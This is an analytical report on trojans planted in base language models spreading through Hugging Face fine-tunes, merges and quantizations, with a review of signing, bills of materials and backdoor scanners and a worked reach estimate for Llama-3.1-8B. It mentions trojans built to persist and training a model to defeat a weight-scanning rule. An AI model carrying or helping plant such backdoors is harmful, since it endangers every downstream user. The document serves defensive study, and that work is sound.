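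| Warnings along declared links | 2.4 | 68.5% of links exist, and half the warned owners replace their models |
| Warnings plus complete bills of materials | 1.8 | All links exist, and half the owners replace their models |
| Scanning before release | 0.4 | The scanner finds 36 of 41 trojans, and the publisher withholds any model it flags |

**Signing** lets users check that files came from the publisher. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the files, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker who steals a Hugging Face login but not the private key can't produce a valid signature for altered weights.

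Signing would therefore help most against replaced files and re-registered names. If an attacker replaces the toy tree's base after all six descendants exist, expected reach is 0.9, and a loader that rejects unsigned weights would reduce it to 0. The check has to be automatic, because programs like those Nguyen and colleagues studied don't verify the models they load.

A **bill of materials** is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base, datasets and licence. It doesn't stop a trojan from spreading, but it makes the descendants easier to find. Chen and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face also require a checksum of the base. If the base's files were later replaced, investigators could then tell which version a fine-tune came from instead of guessing from its upload date.

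Adoption is the main obstacle. Of the 378 popular models that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, 96% had at least one of five basic fields missing or wrong. Chen and colleagues also interviewed two industry developers and an academic about signing and bills of materials. The interviewees saw benefits for traceability, but adoption would depend on keeping the extra cost and effort down. Hugging Face could reduce that effort by having its training and quantization tools record the base model and its checksum automatically.

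**Warnings passed down the tree** would mark every known descendant as soon as someone flagged the base. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar system, in which a database of known model risks, modelled on the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, would send automatic alerts. False alarms from wrong links should be rare, since nearly all the declared links in their sample were correct. But the label should read "at risk" rather than "contains a trojan", because in the toy tree the trojan is absent from an average of 2.5 of the six descendants.

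The figure of 2.4 in the table depends heavily on how many warned owners act. If every one did, expected reach would fall to 1.4, all of it in descendants that the warning never reached. The warning system's speed may matter even more than its coverage, because a fast warning could discourage people from building on a suspect model while investigators are still testing it.

### What current scanners can find

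The 0.4 in the last row of the table is a best case. It uses the results of Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews. The scanner has the suspect model write text without a prompt, in the hope that the model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and will repeat the trigger. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger or the malicious output.

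According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with trojans that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For trojans that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies between answers, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

The sample of clean models is too small to justify scanning the whole hub. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, experts could investigate each alarm for a few dozen major bases, but not for hundreds of thousands of derivatives. The tests also covered only models with up to 14 billion weights, while Inkling has 952 billion.

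Triggers that are topics or styles are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trojan that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. A score that compared the suspect model with a second model made that text stand out. The text would not have set off the trojan, but it gave investigators a topic to examine.

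Other scanners read the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a scoring rule before testing it on new trigger designs. For all 14 ordinary trojans, the highest-ranked word or part of a word in the whole vocabulary belonged to the trigger. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were tiny by current standards. An attacker who knew the rule could train a model to defeat it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but no longer had the highest score overall.

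Reese and colleagues give reason to doubt that such results will carry over to large models. In their programme, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, but on large ones the traces of a trojan became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that causes the bad behaviour, did better on large models but needed much more computing. They still consider large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that ordinary models can learn accidental shortcuts that act like trojans, so an alarm does not prove that anyone attacked the model.

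*TokenScanner* (2026) checks image-model adapters for trojans by testing every vocabulary entry as a possible trigger. It produced no false alarms on clean adapters trained under matching conditions. Most fragments of a trigger, and many words similar to it in meaning or form, also set off the trojan, so a scanner has more chances to find it. This could help with large trees of image models such as FLUX.1-dev's, where fine-tunes and adapters make up 88.5% of the operations. But scanning an adapter would not find a trojan in its base model.

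Once a model is in use, a monitor can check for the malicious behaviour instead of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers, using a model's internal activity, almost perfectly separated cases where a trojan was about to act from normal ones, without knowing the trigger. Researchers had planted these trojans for the experiments, so the classifiers could perform much worse on an unknown attacker's trojan. A monitor like this could reduce the number of applications in which a trojan does harm, but not the number of models that contain it.

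### Concentration also helps defenders

Most fine-tunes come from a few base models, which makes those models attractive to attackers but also easier to protect. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Methods such as trigger inversion are too expensive to run on the whole hub, but a well-funded team could apply them to 52 models. Chen and colleagues recorded an average of 7,432 new derivatives a week, but only 192 new models that served as bases. They conclude that checking the root models of large clusters, and each operation that alters a model, would bring the most benefit for the effort.

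Checking only the roots would miss a trojan that entered further down. In the toy tree, a trojan in the fine-tune reaches almost as far as one in the base, and most of IBM's Granite tree descends from two fine-tunes. A priority list should therefore rank all models, not only roots, by their number of descendants, and include the most popular copies from repackagers.

A scan result is also valid only for the exact files scanned, and those files can change. During the 17 weekly snapshots, Chen and colleagues identified 13,666 base models, more than a quarter of the total, with commits that seemed to go beyond documentation, though many of these commits may not have changed the weights. Each scan result should list the hashes of the scanned files, and any new weight file should trigger another scan.

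The best time to scan a model is before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives people partial access to a model before publishing the weights. If outside testers find a trojan while the weights are still on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw the model completely.

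## A worked estimate for one base model, and how to check it

Suppose that Llama-3.1-8B already had a trojan in its weights when Meta published its *Llama 3.1 8B* page on 23 July 2024. There is no sign that it did. How many models would the trojan have reached by 25 June 2025, the date of Chen and colleagues' map? The map is a good starting point because it covers the whole hub and they measured how many links it lacks. As before, the trojan counts as working if it succeeds on at least 10% of triggered inputs.

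### Counting the descendants

The map puts 13,725 models in the Llama-3.1-8B cluster, including the base itself. In the hand-checked sample, 97.2% of declared links were correct, and uploaders had declared 68.5% of the real ones. A first correction is therefore

13,725 × 0.972 / 0.685 ≈ 19,500

This is rough, partly because the sample contained only popular text-generation models, while most of the cluster is obscure. Multiplying by 0.972 also removes some models that belong in the tree, because at least one of the "wrong" links pointed to the right parent. The biggest problem is that missing links compound with depth. If uploaders omitted links independently, and the true tree had the depths assumed below, the map would show only 47% of the descendants and the real total would be about 28,500.

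That figure is probably too high, because the tree almost certainly includes its most important link, from Llama-3.1-8B to Meta's chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many developers build on the chat version instead of the raw checkpoint. In *Add `base_model` metadata*, Hugging Face employee sbrandeis asked Meta to declare the chat version as a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B. Without that line of metadata, the tree would lose the whole branch. At least 71% of the cluster is two or more steps from the base, which would be hard to explain if the branch were missing.

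Other branches depend on less certain links. In *Llama-3.1-8B-rooted*, Nelathan describes a merge of 12 models and lists the base as NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of Meta's model that NousResearch uploaded. Models built on this copy appear in Meta's tree only if NousResearch declared where its weights came from.

### Splitting them by operation

Whether the compromise survives in a descendant depends on how that descendant was made, so the next step is to count the fine-tunes, merges and quantizations. Chen and colleagues give 51% fine-tuning, 7% merging and 41% quantization for this cluster, but they don't define these percentages.

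They do not look like shares of models. Applied to FLUX.1-dev, the same column would give 546 merged models, when Chen and colleagues found only 551 merged computer-vision models on the entire hub. One image model is unlikely to account for nearly all of them. It would also give 3,165 quantizations, compared with 687 for computer vision hub-wide. (The comparison for quantizations is weaker, because only a third of quantized models have a task label, while 92% of merged models do.)

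The percentages don't fit as shares of models or as shares of the steps along chains of descent. Nearly all of FLUX.1-dev's descendants are direct children, so most of its chains have one step, and counting steps should give about the same answer as counting models.

Some labels are wrong as well. basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* contains only 4-bit and 8-bit builds, yet Hugging Face lists it among 2,831 fine-tunes.

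The estimate below treats the percentages as shares of models and then tests whether this matters. Chen and colleagues count adapters as fine-tunes, so the table splits the 51% between adapters and other fine-tunes in the proportion that Wei and colleagues found across the hub, where adapters are slightly more common. For merges, the table uses rates halfway between those for one trojaned parent and those for all parents trojaned, because sometimes only some of a merge's parents descend from the compromised model. In Nelathan's merge, for example, most parents come from Llama 3.1, but at least three seem, from their names, to descend from the older Llama 3.

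| Operation | Share of descendants | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adapter training | 27% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Merging | 7% | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Quantization | 41% | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.57** | **0.87** | **0.98** |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The estimate applies the rate for 4 or 8 bits to all quantizations, even though some repositories also hold 2-bit files. tensorblock's *meta-llama-3.1-8b-GGUF* offers versions from 2 to 8 bits. The map counts this repository as one model, and a trojan that fails at 2 bits could still work in the larger files.

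The uncertain percentages matter little. Replacing them with the mix for the whole hub (79% fine-tunes and adapters, 19% quantizations and 2% merges) lowers the final central estimate by 2% and the low estimate by 16%. The low estimate falls more because a naive trojan is much more likely to survive quantization than fine-tuning.

### Applying the survival rates

At most 29% of the 19,500 descendants can be direct children of the base, so we can't simply multiply 19,500 by the averages in the table, which would work only if every descendant were one step away. The calculation below assumes that 25% of descendants are one step from the base, 45% two, 20% three and 10% four. Ma and colleagues found that most of their fine-tuning trees are similarly shallow, stopping within two generations, although a few go beyond 15.

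Raising the average rate of 0.87 to the power of the depth would be wrong. Quantizations make up a large part of that average, and they almost never have children, so they come at the end of a line. The steps before the last are mostly fine-tunes. A better formula uses the average rate r for the last step and the full fine-tuning rate f for every earlier one:

expected reach = N × r × (0.25 + 0.45f + 0.20f² + 0.10f³)

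With N = 19,500, r = 0.87 and f = 0.75, the bracket comes to 0.74 and the expected reach to about 12,500.

| Assumption about depth | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every descendant one step away | 11,100 | 16,900 | 19,000 |
| The assumed spread of depths | 4,500 | 12,500 | 18,000 |

Accounting for depth, the number of successive fine-tunes, reduces the low estimate by more than half but the high one by only about 6%. A trojan built to persist survives a second or third fine-tune almost as easily as the first, while a naive one rarely survives two.

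### The same result in downloads

Counting models gives the Instruct model no more weight than tensorblock's repository, which had 61 downloads in the month before Hugging Face's page was saved. *Llama 3.1 Models*, a catalogue from the hosting company Featherless AI, appears to list 6.2 million downloads for Instruct, 572,000 for the base model and 393,000 for Hermes-3, another fine-tune. These are the three most downloaded 8-billion-parameter models among those at the top of its list.

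The base has the trojan by assumption. Treating the other two as direct full fine-tunes gives:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected downloads with a working trojan | 2.5 million | 5.5 million | 6.8 million |
| Share of the three models' downloads | 36% | 77% | 95% |

The central estimate of 77% depends heavily on whether the trojan survived Meta's chat training. It works in about 99% of these downloads if it did, and in 12% if it didn't. Meta's page showed 1,566,554 downloads of the base model in a month, nearly three times the catalogue's figure, probably because the two counts come from different dates. Using the larger number raises the central estimate only to 80%.

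The number of applications is harder to estimate. Meta's page lists 100 Spaces that use the base. A list of names from the software security company Endor Labs seems to cover much the same Spaces. Nine of the names on it are copies of one tool, obliteratus, and another ten contain "Quant" and appear to be tools for quantizing whichever model a user picks. Many of these Spaces may mention Llama-3.1-8B only as an option, so they would not all expose users to the trojan.

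### The same result at two detection dates

The growth curve fitted to this cluster gave about 70 declared descendants two weeks after release and 9,000 after six months. The table uses the same link correction and survival rates, and counts all the early descendants as direct children.

| Trojan found after | Declared descendants | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 70 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
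| Six months | 9,000 | 2,900 | 8,200 | 11,800 |
| Eleven months (June 2025) | 13,725 | 4,500 | 12,500 | 18,000 |

The two-week row is much less reliable than it looks, because its central figure ranges from zero to nearly 600 depending on the ceiling chosen for the curve. The six-month row may be slightly low, because the tree was probably shallower then than in June 2025.

### Which input matters most

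Changing one input at a time, and keeping the rest at their central values, shows where better evidence would help.

| Input | Range tried | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of full fine-tuning | 0.3 to 0.95 | 6,000 to 16,800 |
| Missing links | 74% of links declared, to independent omissions at every step | 11,600 to 18,300 |
| Depth | 29% one step away and the rest two, to 10%, 30%, 30% and 30% at one to four steps | 13,900 to 10,500 |
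| Survival of adapter training | 0.5 to 0.99 | 11,000 to 12,900 |
| Survival of quantization | 0.8 to 0.99 | 11,600 to 12,800 |
| Survival of merging | 0.4 to 0.95 | 12,200 to 12,800 |

Full fine-tuning matters most because it affects the estimate twice, once for models that are fine-tunes themselves and again for everything built on them. It is also the operation with the best evidence, but Cui and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion weights. A few experiments on models the size of Llama-3.1-8B would narrow this estimate more than a perfect family tree.

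Merging hardly matters here because merges are only 7% of the tree, even though its range of survival rates is the second widest, behind that of full fine-tuning. The order of the table could be quite different for a base whose descendants are mostly merges.

### Simulating correlated survival

The total of 12,500 is an average, and the actual number could be far from it because so many descendants share an ancestor. If each of the 19,500 descendants instead kept or lost the trojan independently, the standard deviation would be under 70 models, and almost every simulated run would land between 12,300 and 12,700.

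Suppose 80% of the models two or more steps down descend from Instruct. With the central rates, the trojan has a 75% chance of surviving in Instruct. The expected reach is 14,700 if it survives and 5,900 if it does not, because the whole branch is then clean. The average is still 0.75 × 14,700 + 0.25 × 5,900 ≈ 12,500, but the standard deviation is now at least 3,800.

Sharing an ancestor doesn't change the expected total, which is the sum of each model's own probability of failing, because those probabilities stay the same. But it can make many models fail at once, causing large losses that would be unlikely if the models failed independently.

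The descendants also share the trojan itself. The simulation described earlier, which works down from the base and draws survival at random for each step, therefore needs four additions:

1. At the start of each run, draw one column of survival rates, low, central or high, and use it throughout.
2. Add missing descendants to the tree, attaching some of them in whole branches, since one omitted link can hide many models.
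3. If one account made many models with the same script, draw their survival together.
4. Record the number of downloads as well as the number of models.

The main features of the result are predictable without a computer. Give the low and high columns a 25% chance each and the central column 50%. These weights are a guess, and they lead to six broad outcomes:

| Kind of trojan | Survives in Instruct? | Probability | Expected reach |
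|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 17.5% | 3,100 |
| Low | Yes | 7.5% | 7,700 |
| Central | No | 12.5% | 5,900 |
| Central | Yes | 37.5% | 14,700 |
| High | No | 1.25% | 7,400 |
| High | Yes | 23.75% | 18,500 |

The overall average is 11,900, but none of the six outcomes is within 2,800 of it. The outcomes fall into two groups, with roughly a 39% chance of fewer than 8,000 affected models and a 61% chance of more than 14,000. A full simulation would blur these groups, because other popular fine-tunes would also pass on the trojan or lose it and the link correction is uncertain. Reporting the two groups would still be more honest than giving a single figure with a margin of error.

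An investigator who knows the trigger can also easily remove much of this uncertainty by testing Instruct directly. With the central rates, that one test would change the estimate from 12,500 to either 14,700 or 5,900.

### Trying a newer model

Chen and colleagues' cluster sizes end in July 2025, so a 2026 model has no equally good starting point. Hugging Face's pages show direct children, which is enough for a partial estimate. For example, the page for thetrillioniar's *size-comparison* lists it among 1,051 fine-tunes of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025, and shows that Qwen3-0.6B is itself a fine-tune of Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

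At the central rate, a trojan in Qwen3-0.6B would work in about 790 of the 1,051 fine-tunes. A trojan in Qwen3-0.6B-Base would have to survive two rounds of fine-tuning, so it would work in about 590. Both figures underestimate total reach because they leave out quantizations, merges, deeper descendants and fine-tunes whose uploaders named no parent.

### Six checks on someone else's estimate

Most mistakes in an estimate of this kind are visible from how its author describes the number.

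| Error | How to recognise it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a family or architecture as one checkpoint | It covers "Llama" or "BERT", with no size or version | Too high |
| Counting every descendant as infected | The number of affected models equals the size of the tree | Too high |
| Including bulk uploads | The base has thousands of direct children but few grandchildren, with names in a pattern | Too high as a measure of harm |
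| Reading downloads as users | The number of "users" or "victims" equals a download count | Usually too high |
| Ignoring private use | It covers only public repositories, with no allowance for company copies or hosted models | Too low |
| Applying one laboratory survival rate everywhere | Quantization, fine-tuning and merging all have the same rate | Too high or too low, depending on the trojan tested |

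Counting across the model family is an error unless the attacker poisoned training data that its checkpoints share, in which case that count may be the right starting point.

A similar mistake is to count every model connected to a base instead of only its descendants. Nelathan's merge connects the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 trees, but a trojan in Llama 3.1 can't travel up through the merge into Llama 3. Laufer and colleagues suggest that more merging could eventually connect nearly all the models on the hub. A count of connected models would then approach the size of the hub, no matter which base was compromised.

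Bulk uploads are easiest to spot by their names. The accounts datek, huhuhuhus and xueyj published adapters called *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1718155209*, *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1719581610* and *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1728053608*, respectively. If the final numbers are Unix timestamps, a standard format that counts seconds since the start of 1970, they correspond to 12 June, 28 June and 4 October 2024. The last two match the dates when the accounts uploaded the files. A script almost certainly generated the names, and the June dates fit the spam that Lambert and Brand noticed in Qwen's derivatives that month. Three adapters can't explain a cluster of 32,000 models, but they show that the pattern spans several accounts.

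Download counts are most misleading for small models because automated requests inflate those counts in particular. Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as six competing organisations combined, but this does not mean that they have as many users.

Using a single survival rate for every step can distort the Llama estimate in either direction. Cui and colleagues' persistent trojan had a 100% survival rate, and applying that rate throughout gives 19,500 affected models, more than the high estimate. Applying the low fine-tuning rate of 0.3 throughout gives 2,400, about half the low estimate, mostly because it assumes that quantization is as disruptive as fine-tuning.

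### Published counts put through the checks

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a real base model's reach that includes both survival rates and use, but three published counts come close enough to test.

In its risk analysis, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counts 10,247 models that depend on the BERT architecture and warns that tampering could affect downstream models. This number fails the first check as an estimate for one compromised checkpoint, because it counts models that share a design but not necessarily any weights. Two years later, when the hub was much larger, Chen and colleagues' map showed 5,483 direct children of bert-base-uncased, the best-known checkpoint. The 10,247 figure would make more sense as an estimate for a flaw in the software that runs BERT models, since that could affect them all.

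Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 models, 90.1% of those they analysed, to 161 base models. An attacker would have to compromise all 161 to put all of those descendants at risk. The average is about 610 descendants per base model, before any allowance for survival. Some base models may share descendants, because many of the paper's "base models" are themselves fine-tunes.

The 90.1% does not apply to the whole hub either. Ma and colleagues started from models that applications used, so their data include the relatives of popular models and miss most unconnected ones. Their 109,211 models were about 6% of those on the hub at the time.

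Nguyen and colleagues avoided the first two errors in their study of flagged models because they searched for exact names and did not assume that all 419 children were unsafe. But they counted only direct, declared children and public code, so they underestimated the total extent. More than half of those children's downloads (11,925 of 22,963) were of the 24 children of distilbert-student.

In the same data, only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent had a parent that the scanner had also flagged. For the other 98%, the problem may have entered when someone made or saved the derivative, or the scanner may have missed it in the parent. Finding the same kind of flaw throughout a family tree therefore does not prove that it came from the base model. Before attributing a group of trojaned models to one compromised ancestor, an investigator should check that the models and the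 ancestor all respond to the same trigger.
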